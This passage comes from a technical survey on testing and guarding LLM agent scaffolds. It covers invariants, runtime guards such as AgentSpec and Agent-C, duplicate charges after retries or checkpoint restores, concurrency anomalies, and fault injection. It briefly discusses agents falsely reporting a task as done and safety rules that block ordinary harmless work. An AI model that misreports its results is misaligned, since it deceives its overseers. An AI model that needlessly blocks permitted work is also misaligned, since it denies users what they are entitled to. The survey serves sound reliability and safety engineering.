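The rule "the agent reported the failure truthfully" fails the test of observation, because a program can't reliably tell what free text asserts. But a scaffold usually records a status too, and a checker can compare that status with the outside world. If the status is "done" and the payment service has no record of a charge, the report is false, however the model worded it. When the scaffold writes the message, a tester can compare the exact text with what happened. Joshi's "aborted" command would fail this comparison.

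Elkoussy and Perez also check part of the model's final answer. Their rule requires every file path, number or identifier in that answer to have appeared in some tool's output. An invented confirmation number would violate the rule, but the rule misses a false sentence if its numbers all appeared in tool outputs. It also flags correct details that the model gave from memory.

Checking that an agent chose the right city can require a second model when the city appears in free text. In an example from Invariant Labs' *Invariant testing*, a software library for testing agents, a user asks about the weather in Paris and the agent answers about London. The library uses GPT-4o to find the place names in the answer, then compares the two cities with an ordinary equality check, so the verdict depends on a model that can make its own errors. A program can do the whole check if the city appears in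 a fixed field. For example, if a person approved a hotel booking in Paris, the city in the booking request must be Paris. This check establishes that the scaffold booked the city the person approved, but not that Paris was the right choice.

"The agent caused no harm" has no agreed definition that a tester could check. A tester can still list particular harms, such as cancelling a flight the passenger has already taken, or list the records a task may change and treat any other change as a violation. Both lists will be incomplete. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as bad advice, misinformation or leaked private details, which leave no distinctive pattern of tool calls.

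A vague rule can sometimes be replaced with a narrower one. Under one τ²-bench rule, an agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want something for the delay". Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a wrong payment costs.

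### Joshi's catalogue

Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, from November 2026, is a much longer list of such rules. It covers 30 design decisions, from how a turn ends to what an approval request shows. For each decision it gives the options, an invariant, the cases that tend to break it, and a test. Most of the invariants have several clauses, and together they have 83. Joshi tagged 56 of them as tested, meaning that a test had passed in Joshi's own scaffold, a desktop program called Crewroom. Joshi tagged another 12 as believed, often after reasoning them out or seeing them hold only once, and the remaining 15 as open, meaning unresolved or known to be false in Crewroom.

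Joshi then checked Crewroom against a list of 30 items, one for each decision. Eleven held, 14 did not, and five were untested. An item failed if any part of it failed, so the clause at its centre could still be sound. The results for the six rules above were mixed:

| Rule | Tag of the central clause | Result for the whole item |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Tested, for both approval requests and stored permissions | Requests untested; stored permissions held |
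| Stopping | Tested | Failed: a running command continued after the stop |
| Call endings | Tested | Held |
| Retry limit | Tested | Failed: one layer repeated another's retries |
| Spending cap | Tested | Held |
| Logging | Tested | Held |
| Credentials | Open | Failed; Joshi gives no details |

All of this evidence comes from one scaffold, Crewroom, which Joshi built. Joshi also wrote the checklist and the scoring rule and did the scoring, with no second rater. The program is private and the tests are unpublished, so nobody else can repeat them. The check used a simulated model provider and a mode in which the scaffold takes one instruction and exits. Most scenarios ran only once. Joshi also tried ten other scaffolds and adopted some of their rules, but did not record their versions.

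The failures are more convincing than the passes. A single run is enough to refute an invariant, and a developer has little reason to invent defects in their own product. A pass covers only the scenarios that Joshi thought of. The ratio of 11 to 14 is therefore weak evidence about other scaffolds, but their developers can still use the list to run the same kinds of test on their own code.

### The same rule as a test and as a guard

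A tester checks an invariant against a history after the run, but a scaffold can check the same invariant before each tool call. It adds the proposed call to the history so far, evaluates the formula, and refuses the call if it would violate the invariant. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows, as Basin et al. (2012) summarise it, that a program watching another program run can enforce only safety properties.

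*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent tries to transfer money, one rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. The software intercepts the agent's loop before each action, after each result and at the end of the task.

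Wang and colleagues tested it on three kinds of agent:

- **Code.** They gave an agent 750 risky programming instructions and report that their rules caught over 90% of the dangerous programs. By their category counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. The 90% figure fits if one leaves out two categories, with 58 programs, in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. The researchers then judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.
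- **Household robot.** Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 78.57% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.
- **Driving.** The rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios.

Checking a rule's conditions took under three milliseconds on average, while an average run of the code agent took 25.4 seconds. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results show that the language can express these rules and enforce them with little delay. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle dangers that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too broad, such as one that stopped the robot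 from pouring any liquid, even onto a houseplant.

A later comparison was less favourable. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested guards on customer-service tasks with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Agents complied with the rules in 37.79% of cases without a guard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The researchers designed Agent-C themselves, so others might find a smaller gap. One difference is that Agent-C can look up information outside the agent's record of tool calls, which some rules require. For example, a shop may require refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. If the agent has never looked up how the customer paid, the record doesn't contain the answer, and the guard has to query the order database.

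Using one formula for the test and the guard keeps them checking the same rule, but they should use separate evidence. The guard depends on the scaffold's own records, so if a crash restores an approval that the person had revoked, the guard will allow the action. A test that read the same records would miss the error. The test's checker should instead get approvals from the program that plays the person, and effects from the outside service.

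### A scaffold that does nothing

A scaffold that never calls a tool is useless, but it satisfies all six formulas. It makes no unapproved payments, exceeds no budget and leaks no keys. Testers therefore need to pair every invariant with a fault-free run in which the task must succeed. For the subscription, the person approves the renewal, and the payment service must show exactly one charge when the run ends. If a scripted model supplies the right tool calls, a failure in this run points to the scaffold or the test set-up rather than the model's judgement.

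Safety rules can block ordinary work. Joshi describes a change to Crewroom that hid credential files from the agent and passed a security review that measured only what the change blocked. When the reviewers tried ordinary work, an agent started in a subfolder could no longer read the project's own settings file, and some other projects lost access to theirs. Joshi now requires every security change to pass a fixed set of ordinary tasks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, five general rules from Kekatos and colleagues would have interrupted 79.2% of harmless runs, because a banking agent's job is to make payments.

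Guards don't always reduce task success. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% and the share of tasks completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%. Hong and colleagues also found that enforcing rules in code did not lower task completion and often raised it. They suggest that the model can learn from a refusal what was wrong and try something permitted. What happens after the refusal also seems to matter. Elkoussy and Perez compared two guards. One blocks a call with a warning but lets the model insist, and it improved compliance in five of seven models. The other ends the run after three violations of the same rule. It was the worst setting for four of the seven models because the agent had no chance to recover.

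The success check should exercise the same part of the scaffold as the invariant. A scaffold that never retries would satisfy the retry limit, so the success check for that limit uses a provider that fails once and then recovers. In the stopping check, the person stops one turn and then starts another, which must run normally. The credentials check confirms that a tool with permission to use a token receives it.

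A working scaffold can also satisfy a rule because the situation it covers never arises. One of the five rules of Kekatos and colleagues covers the removal of protections, such as unlocking a door. It never fired on AgentDojo, because the benchmark has no tool that could remove a protection. A test report should therefore give both the number of violations and the number of runs that contained a stop, a revoked approval or a spent budget.

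## Interrupted tool calls and their effects on outside systems

After a timeout, a charge may or may not exist. The scaffold can resend the request, treat the charge as paid, issue a refund, or abandon the renewal. Trofimov and Novikov show that each choice risks a different error, and that better code in the scaffold can't remove all of these risks without help from the payment service.

### What happened and what the scaffold knows

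The effect-history model, published in September 2026, uses a notation that separates events from the scaffold's observations. `externalize(a1, e1)` means that attempt a1 produced the effect e1, such as a charge, and `observe(a1, unknown)` means that the outcome of a1 is unknown to the scaffold.

The model also groups operations into workflows, such as booking a trip. A scaffold ends a workflow by committing or aborting it. Committing a workflow means treating it as complete, with every required operation having taken effect. An effect survives if no later action neutralizes it. Trofimov and Novikov call an execution safe if the surviving effects are consistent with how the workflow ended.

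In one example, an agent has a budget of €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the scaffold aborts the trip and cancels the hotel. The airline doesn't give refunds, so the flight stays booked. A checker that looked at each call separately would find nothing wrong.

### Acting on an unknown outcome

Trofimov and Novikov list eight anomalies, which are patterns that a safe history must not contain. Three of them occur when a scaffold acts while an outcome is unknown. Here they are for the subscription renewal, in slightly simplified notation.

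**Duplicated effect.** The scaffold retries, but the first charge had gone through:

```
attempt(a1, renew)
externalize(a1, charge 1)
observe(a1, unknown)
attempt(a2, renew)
externalize(a2, charge 2)
```

Both attempts serve one logical operation, `renew`, so the second charge is a violation.

**Missing effect.** The scaffold assumes success, but the request never reached the service:

```
attempt(a1, renew)
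observe(a1, unknown)
commit(order)
```

The history contains no `externalize` entry, so the scaffold has completed an order that nobody paid for. A test of "at least one charge" needs a deadline by which the charge must appear, and the commit serves as that deadline.

**Orphaned compensation.** A compensation is an action meant to reverse an earlier effect, such as a refund. The scaffold issues one without knowing whether there is anything to reverse:

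```
attempt(a1, renew)
observe(a1, unknown)
compensate(c1, a1)
externalize(c1, refund)
```

If the charge never happened, the customer receives 1,200 they never paid. Trofimov and Novikov count the refund as a violation even if the charge exists, because the scaffold issued it without confirming the charge. In that case the payment service's ledger would show a charge and a matching refund, which looks normal. A checker therefore also needs the scaffold's record of what information it had at the time. A refund tool that first looks up the charge, and pays only if it finds one, avoids the problem.

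### Five more anomalies

The other five can occur even when the scaffold knows the outcome of every call:

| Anomaly | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompensated residue | The scaffold aborts a trip, but the non-refundable flight remains | Delaying the purchase, or a cancellation that fully reverses it |
| Premature externalization | An agent sends a job offer, and then the manager refuses to approve it | A preview, or a provisional hold that expires |
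| Contaminated speculation | One branch of a plan reserves a room and another sends invitations naming it; the scaffold then drops the first branch and releases the room | Tracking which effects depend on which, and delaying the dependent ones |
| Conflicting externalization | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates to a file, both based on the same old version | A rule or program that puts the updates in order |
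| Phantom compensation | An agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it | Control over who sees the offer before it is final |

Not every scaffold should try to exclude all eight. An agent that negotiates, for example, has to send an offer before it can find out how the other side will respond. A tester therefore needs to know which guarantees the scaffold is supposed to give. Trofimov and Novikov leave out planning errors, such as booking the wrong city, and don't prove that their list is complete.

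### Four limits of black-box tools

A black-box tool accepts requests and returns replies, but gives the scaffold no other way to find out or control what it does. Suppose such a payment tool times out, and it offers neither a status lookup nor a safe way to repeat the request. The scaffold has these options:

- If it retries, it risks a duplicated effect, because the first charge may exist.
- If it commits, it risks a missing effect, because the charge may not exist.
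- If it compensates, it issues a refund without evidence of a charge.
- If it aborts without compensating, it risks leaving a charge behind as residue.

If the payment request times out, the scaffold can wait, which causes no new error but leaves the renewal unresolved. No retry policy or more capable model can determine whether the charge went through, because the scaffold receives the same timeout either way. The payment service can solve this by offering a status lookup, or by accepting a repeated request and returning the original result.

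The remaining limits concern effects that can't be undone. When two agents make irreversible changes to the same resource and the order matters, there is no general way to repair a conflict afterwards, so their order has to be set in advance. Reversing an effect also doesn't reverse what outsiders have already done in response to it. And when a workflow needs several irreversible effects from different services, the scaffold can't guarantee that either all of them happen or none do, because it may crash after the first and be unable to finish the rest or undo the first.

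Databases handle this last case by requiring every participant to prepare its change and guarantee that it can commit before any of them does. Most web services and mail servers have no such step. Trofimov and Novikov present all four limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work.

### What 98,291 tools declare

Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard with a public registry of servers. The standard lets a server give scaffolds four optional yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world.

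Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the registry on July 27, 2026. It listed 18,688 servers, of which 9,234 had a remote address. They asked each of these for its list of tools, and 4,838 servers returned a total of 98,291. One publisher, pipeworx, accounted for 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0%, and it had filled in all four hints on every one. This has a large effect on the results:

| | All tools | Without pipeworx |
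|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |

Even a complete set of hints doesn't resolve an unknown outcome. The hint that a call is safe to repeat doesn't include a key for identifying repeated requests, and no hint specifies how to look up an outcome or reverse an effect. A later version of MCP added experimental "tasks", which return a handle that the scaffold can use to request the final status. But if the network drops the reply containing the handle, the scaffold doesn't know whether the server created the task.

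The census covers only what servers declare, since Trofimov and Novikov never called the tools. Some services may suppress duplicates without declaring it, but a scaffold can't safely rely on undeclared behaviour.

### An idempotency key that changes

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries out the request at most once. If a payment service gets the same key twice, it returns the first result instead of charging again. An ordinary program can easily resend the same request with the same key, but in an agent, the model may write the request again after an error, possibly in different words.

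Suppose a scaffold makes the key by applying a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, to the whole tool call. The model first requests a renewal with the memo "Annual renewal for Acme". After the timeout, it requests the same renewal with the memo "Renew Acme's annual plan":

k₁ = H(renew, Acme, 1200, "Annual renewal for Acme")

k₂ = H(renew, Acme, 1200, "Renew Acme's annual plan")

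The two keys differ, so the service treats the retry as a new order and charges the card again. The scaffold could leave the memo out of the hash, but that makes the opposite error more likely, because the text of a call doesn't determine whether it is a repeat. If the customer orders two identical gift subscriptions, both calls get the same key and the service ignores the second order.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a closely related failure. Many scaffolds save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that they can restore after an error. An agent sent a bank transfer with a unique reference and then crashed. The scaffold restored a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the model generated a new reference when it repeated the transfer. The simulated bank detected duplicates by reference, so it paid again. This happened in all 10 trials with a restored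 checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one.

The perfect score isn't surprising, since a new random reference will almost never match the old one, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models reword requests. It shows that a key stored only in the agent's conversation is lost when the scaffold restores an earlier version of that conversation. Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated tool calls or related problems from 12 agent frameworks, such as CrewAI sending emails twice.

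### The repair

The scaffold should choose the key, and it should do so once for each logical operation:

1. When the scaffold accepts a call as a new operation, it creates a key that doesn't depend on the wording.
2. It stores the key and the exact request in a durable log, before it sends anything.
3. It sends the request with the key.
4. After a timeout or restart, it sends the stored request again with the stored key, or asks the service what happened.
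5. It records the outcome and closes the operation.

The second step must come before the third for the same reason that a scaffold should log a call before running the tool. The log must also be stored outside the state that a checkpoint restores, or the repair would fail the same way as the bank transfer.

Resending the stored request also prevents the scaffold from sending new wording under the old key. A service that receives two different requests with the same key might return the old result, reject the second request or charge again. *afterstate*, a small open-source testing tool released in August 2026, covers this case along with lost responses and duplicate requests. It checks the service's database for more than one effect per key. The current version sends the requests itself, so it tests whether a service handles repeated keys correctly but not whether a scaffold sends the right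 ones.

The scaffold still has to recognize that the model's new call belongs to the old operation. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second language model compare the new call with the log. If only details such as the timestamp differ, the scaffold returns the recorded result. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call and that an attacker could fool it. The scaffold could instead refuse any new charge to a customer while an earlier one is unresolved. This simpler rule would sometimes delay a legitimate second order, but a program can enforce it without interpreting the text.

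Restoring a checkpoint can bring back approvals as well as requests. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent used a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After a restore, it still held the approval but had no record of using it, and could delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the simulated service checked only the approval's signature, but the service rejected all attempts when it kept a list of used approvals. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) later turned requirements of this kind into a machine-checked model and used it to test five agent frameworks.

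### Reconciliation and Xu's experiment

A safeguard against a second charge doesn't always show whether the first one happened. To find out, the scaffold may need reconciliation, which means querying the outside system after a failure to check whether an effect took place. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) reports an experiment that tests the two safeguards separately.

Xu built a scaffold and a simulated service with three operations: adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case from one state to another. The service kept its own record of effects, separate from the scaffold's log. Xu then injected ten classes of fault:

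- **Interrupted actions:** a crash after the scaffold reserves an action in its log, a crash just before the effect, a crash just after it, and a lost or delayed reply.
- **Damaged records:** a failure to save evidence of the action, a failure to log its completion, and tampering with the evidence.
- **Other faults:** an invalid authorization, a duplicate request, and a pause or stop.

Xu compared four configurations of the scaffold. They had very different speeds in runs without faults:

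| Configuration | Safeguards | Operations per second, Windows | Operations per second, Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | Runs even unauthorized actions; no durable record | 20.57 | 318.81 |
| Fail-closed | Rejects invalid authorizations | 21.50 | 319.16 |
| Durable authorization | Also stores authorizations and keeps an ordinary log | 11.65 | 163.21 |
| Full | Also reserves actions in a ledger, uses idempotency keys, reconciles after crashes and seals its evidence | 3.00 | 41.94 |

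Xu also tested three ablations, each of which removed one part of the full configuration: the ledger functions, the reconciliation, or the sealing of evidence. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and another 7,513 on Linux. The counts below are per platform.

In trials with duplicate requests or crashes just after an effect, each of the three simpler configurations repeated effects in 117 of 200 trials, while the full configuration repeated none in 200. The full configuration also determined the outcome in all 100 trials with a crash just after the effect. Without reconciliation, it still repeated no effects, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of those 100 trials.

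This result depends partly on how the scaffold handles unfinished actions. When it received a repeated request for an unfinished action, it reported the outcome as ambiguous instead of sending the request again. If a service returns the original result for a repeated key, as Trofimov and Novikov suggest, a scaffold can learn the outcome by resending the request. The experiment therefore shows that suppressing duplicates is not enough for recovery by itself, but it doesn't rule out using keys for recovery.

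Removing the ledger functions caused different failures. There were still no repeated effects, but in all 170 relevant trials an effect occurred without a final entry in the scaffold's records. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full configuration. This ablation removed four related functions at once, so Xu can't tell which of them mattered. Without sealing, the scaffold detected none of 89 known cases of tampering, while the full configuration detected all 89.

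Xu couldn't confirm that the original lost-reply faults had worked as intended, so a later supplement repeated that part with better records. Each simpler configuration repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full configuration did so in none. The simpler configurations repeated every alert and ticket update but no case transitions, because the service checked a case's current state before moving it and rejected the second request. Such a check in the outside service can prevent a duplicate even if the scaffold retries without checking whether the first request succeeded.

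Enforcing authorization required far fewer safeguards. All configurations except fail-open blocked the unauthorized actions in all 100 trials, and plain fail-closed was as fast as fail-open. The full configuration ran at about one-seventh of that speed. On Windows, it added 91 milliseconds to an operation at the median and 1.32 seconds at the 95th percentile. The median delay would hardly matter to an agent that waits several seconds for each model reply. Xu didn't time the parts separately, and the Windows machine wrote to an external USB drive, so the figures don't show how much time each safeguard adds.

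The full configuration also does not mark an action as finished until it has saved the evidence. When Xu injected errors into this step, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. A developer might prefer this behavior for payments, where a person can investigate, but not for routine alerts.

The thousands of trials reuse 96 model replies from 24 constructed cases, so they are clustered and far from independent. The Windows and Linux trials used the same inputs, so the second platform checks consistency but doesn't add a new sample. Xu built the scaffold, the service and the record used for scoring, and the code and data aren't public. The model replies were frozen, so no retry could contain new wording. Xu's key was a hash of an action identifier and the request's contents, so rewording a memo would have changed it. The experiment supports using stable keys and reconciliation, but it doesn't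 test whether this key would stay stable with a live model.

### Several agents using one resource

An agent with perfect retries can still do damage if another agent changes the data it is working from. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of June 14 and spends several seconds writing a flight request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to June 21 through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for June 14, although no component has failed.

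Khan calls this stale generation. Suppose operation i reads an item at time rᵢ and finishes at time wᵢ, while another agent's operation j writes the same item at time wⱼ. The anomaly occurs if

rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ

and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. Databases have the same problem, but an agent's gap between reading and writing includes a call to a language model, so it can last for seconds or minutes.

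Khan defines three further anomalies formally. In a causal cascade, an operation survives although it relied on another that the system later aborted. In tool-effect reordering, effects occur in a different order from the one the agent intended. In a phantom tool, an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call. Khan arranges these into five levels of guarantee:

| Level | Anomalies excluded |
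|---|---|
| L0 | None |
| L1 | Stale generation |
| L2 | Also causal cascade |
| L3 | Also tool-effect reordering |
| L4 | Also phantom tool |

Each level is defined by the histories it forbids, as are the guarantees that Elle checks by looking for dependency cycles. The levels are ordered for practical reasons, and Khan notes that 23 other orders would be equally valid.

Khan also wrote detectors for the four anomalies and proved them correct with a program verifier. Three flag exactly the histories that match the definition of their anomaly. The causal-cascade detector can raise false alarms because an ordinary log doesn't record which operations relied on which. The proofs cover how a detector processes the history it is given, so a detector will still miss an anomaly if the log is incomplete.

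Tool effects that occur out of order are particularly relevant to checkers, because the conversation may not show the problem. Khan tested ToolNode, a component of the agent framework LangGraph that runs several tool calls at the same time. The task had five steps that depended on each other, from creating a database to sending live traffic to it. In all 30 runs, GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once, and in 22 the effects occurred in the wrong order. In some runs, the scaffold sent live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet. But LangGraph returned the results in the order of the requests, so the conversation looked correct every time.

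Running the calls one after another removed the problem in all 33 batches that Khan tested, including three from another model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never triggered the problem because it requested one step at a time. The tools and their delays were simulated, so the 22 of 30 figure does not estimate how often the problem occurs in real use.

Agents can also overwrite each other's work. Khan had four agents add their next steps to one shared block of memory in Letta, a system for agents with long-term memory. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without raising an error. In a related bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a later step replaced a to-do list with an empty value at the end of a run. Khan reproduced the loss and showed that a rule for merging updates prevented it.

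To prevent stale generation, a scaffold can lock the data before an agent reads it, or check just before the write whether the data has changed and redo the work if it has. In the one workload where Khan could measure a difference, checking increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by about 8%. Locking raised the cost to as much as 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When many agents compete for the same data, checking also adds a lot of work, because each rejected write wastes about one model reply.

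No one knows how often these anomalies cause harm in practice. Khan found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from MAST, a collection of multi-agent failures, but few of those runs involved agents reading and changing shared data, and the software couldn't parse another 642. A stale read can be harmless. When Khan replaced stale values with fresh ones, an editing agent, which didn't need the old text, kept the same decision in all 100 cases, but a reviewing agent changed its verdict in all 43.

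### Atomix and Cordon

Two systems from 2026 try to control the effects of tool calls before they become permanent. Both place a layer between the agent and its tools and treat several calls as a single transaction, but they divide the work differently.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether they are reversible. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the refundable reservations immediately, so the agent gets real confirmations. It holds back the confirmation email and sends the agent only a notice that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email.

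Atomix also orders the work of different agents. Every transaction T has a position e(T) in a common order, and every resource r has a counter, called its frontier. The transaction may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

The software that coordinates the agents raises a resource's frontier to e(T) only when all earlier transactions on that resource have ended. If another agent has meanwhile changed something that transaction T read, Atomix aborts T and retries it with the new data. In tests where four agents worked on the same orders, there were no conflicting changes with Atomix, compared with about five per run when each call had its own lock.

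Mohammadi and colleagues also injected faults into 30% of the tool calls in τ-bench. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leftover or duplicate effects, while six of the seven alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. The seventh, which restored a checkpoint and replayed the work, completed 53%, which is too close to Atomix's result to count as a difference with only 30 tasks. However, over 500 attempts, the checkpoint method sent 200 emails that should never have gone out, and Atomix sent none.

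*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. It applies file changes to a private copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. Before committing the transaction, it checks the task's steps in combination. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarize it and prepare a message for a chat channel. Each step is ordinary on its own, but Cordon records that the message came from the log and can block the message.

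Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows they had designed. Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45, while versions of existing defences stopped it in 14. The workflows were built around the same kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the gap might be smaller on workflows designed by others. In a separate test, Cordon undid an agent's failed file changes and let the work continue in all 15 trials.

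The main differences are these:

| | Atomix | Cordon |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a transaction | Usually one phase of an agent's work | A whole task |
| Reversible outside actions | Happen at once; Atomix reverses them if it aborts | Wait in the outbox |
| Irreversible outside actions | Wait until the transaction commits | Wait in the outbox |
| Several agents on one resource | Orders their transactions and rejects stale reads | Locks files while saving changes; no general ordering of outside effects |
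| Outcome unknown after sending | Keys prevent duplicates within one running process | Doesn't resend without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Neither Cordon nor Atomix can resolve every unknown outcome. If Cordon crashes after sending a payment request and has no evidence of the result, it relies on an audit or a compensating action to resolve it. This avoids paying twice, but the payment may be missing until someone investigates. Chen and colleagues didn't measure what happens after a lost reply in their experiments. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim an exactly-once guarantee across crashes for a system that runs on several machines, and they tested crash-safe duplicate detection only with small tests of a single process. They also acknowledge that Atomix may release one of several irreversible effects and then fail on the next.

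According to Trofimov and Novikov, both systems only partly protect against duplicated effects and orphaned compensation, because both depend on tools that handle repeated requests correctly. Atomix also covers contaminated speculation and some conflicts between agents, but neither system prevents phantom compensation.

Both systems also depend on correct tool descriptions, and neither can control an action that bypasses its layer. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 forbidden emails. In another test, descriptions that listed too few affected resources led to 66 violations in 200 trials. A tester who trusts these descriptions would miss such errors, so the checker should compare each description with what the tool actually changes in the outside system.

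## Where faults are injected and what agents do next

A scaffold can lose or misread much more than the reply to a payment. A model provider may cut a reply short, another agent's message may arrive incomplete, and the disk may fill up before the scaffold has logged a charge. A tester can cause each of these failures at an injection point, a place where data or control passes between the scaffold and its surroundings:

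| Injection point | What the tester alters | Loud fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | The provider's reply to the scaffold | Server error, timeout | A reply that is empty or cut short |
| Tool reply | What a tool returns | Timeout, "permission denied" | Old, empty or false data |
| Message between agents | What one agent passes to another | The message never arrives | The message arrives with parts missing |
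| Scaffold process | Whether the program keeps running | A crash in mid-turn | A restart from an old checkpoint |
| Storage | Files and logs | Disk full, write error | A missing file or log entry |
| Approval service | The answer to an approval request | No answer | A "yes" to something nobody approved |

A loud fault gives the scaffold a sign that something went wrong, such as an error code, while a silent fault looks like normal operation. The injection point determines which component has to handle the fault. If a model provider returns a server error, the error never reaches the model, so the scaffold's code has to retry or stop. If a tool returns last week's price, the scaffold usually passes it on, and the fault can be caught only if the model checks the date.

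Faults also differ in how long they last. A single fault affects one call, so a retry avoids it, while a persistent fault affects every matching call. One lost reply is enough to test for a duplicate charge, but a scaffold may never reach its retry limit unless the fault persists.

### Model replies

AgentChaos, a software package from 2026, alters the replies that a model provider sends to an agent. It works inside the agent's HTTP client, the code that sends web requests, so the tester doesn't have to change the agent. There are six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30% of its length, garbled characters and a wrong format. A tester can apply each one to the reply's text or to its tool calls, and can inject it once, on the first three calls, on a random 30% of calls or on every call. These options give 48 settings, and combined faults and faults at particular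 positions bring the total to 65.

The developers tested five agent systems with models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and measured how much the faults reduced the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. MapCoder, in which a planner, a coder and a debugger work in sequence, lost up to 49 percentage points on average across the faults. Mini-SE, a single agent with tools, lost less than one point, though on a different benchmark.

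According to the developers, truncation did the most harm because agents can mistake a shortened reply for a finished one, whereas they detect server errors and retry. Truncation was also hard to diagnose afterwards, as the methods the developers tried identified the correct fault type in up to about 52% of all cases but only 4.3% of truncation cases.

The explanation is plausible, but parts of the project's documentation conflict. The AgentChaos package page calls garbled and misformatted replies "the most dangerous in practice", yet in the project's results garbled characters caused a loss of less than seven points. The developers also write that the systems ranked identically with all four models, but their table for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, contradicts this. Although MapCoder lost the most with every model, MAD, a system in which agents debate, lost the second most with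 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2.

A truncated tool call could do damage outside the agent. It will usually fail to parse, but if a scaffold repairs the format instead of rejecting the call, a request to delete `project/build` could become a request to delete `project`. One of AgentChaos's combined faults cuts the reply short and sets the field that marks it as stopped at the length limit. A tester can use this fault to check the invariant that the scaffold runs no tool call from a reply marked this way.

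The tester should also check what the scaffold received. In a sample record from AgentChaos, a simulated server error arrives as ordinary reply text beginning "[API ERROR] HTTP 500". If the status code doesn't change as well, the scaffold's retry code for server errors may never run. The record keeps the original reply beside the altered one, so a checker can tell an injected error from one the model made. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) similarly marks the affected step in the trace when it delays a model call or a message.

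### Random faults in tool replies

Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, placed a random fault injector around an agent's tools. It follows these steps for every call:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Use the number and a table of fault probabilities to choose a fault, or none.
3. If there is no fault, run the tool and return its result.
4. If the fault is one that a retry can overcome, such as a timeout, return an error message without running the tool.
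5. For any other fault, such as stale data, run the tool and return an altered result.

In Gupta's main experiments, each call has an independent 17.5% chance of a fault. Even if every fault were a timeout, a call and its retry would both time out only about 3% of the time (0.175 × 0.175), so one retry is nearly always enough.

The fourth step matters more for safety. In this benchmark, the tool never runs before a timeout, so a timeout always means nothing happened. An agent that blindly resends a payment after a timeout would do well here, but it would charge the customer twice in the subscription example.

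Gupta's early results come from 20 tasks, with two trials per setting, and from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The evidence for Gupta's conclusion that rate limits do the most harm is weak. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs (93.75%) when rate limits were the only fault, and in 77 of 80 (96.25%) with a mixture of faults. The comparison of two agent designs is also weak. A simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one in which the model reviews its own failures recovered from 35 of 52.

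### One altered reply

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, instead change one reply and hold the others constant. Their software first runs the agent normally and stores each tool reply r under the tool's name, the arguments and the call's number i. It then runs the agent again on the same task and answers matching calls from the store, except at a chosen point p:

reply = g(r) if (tool, i) = p, and r otherwise.

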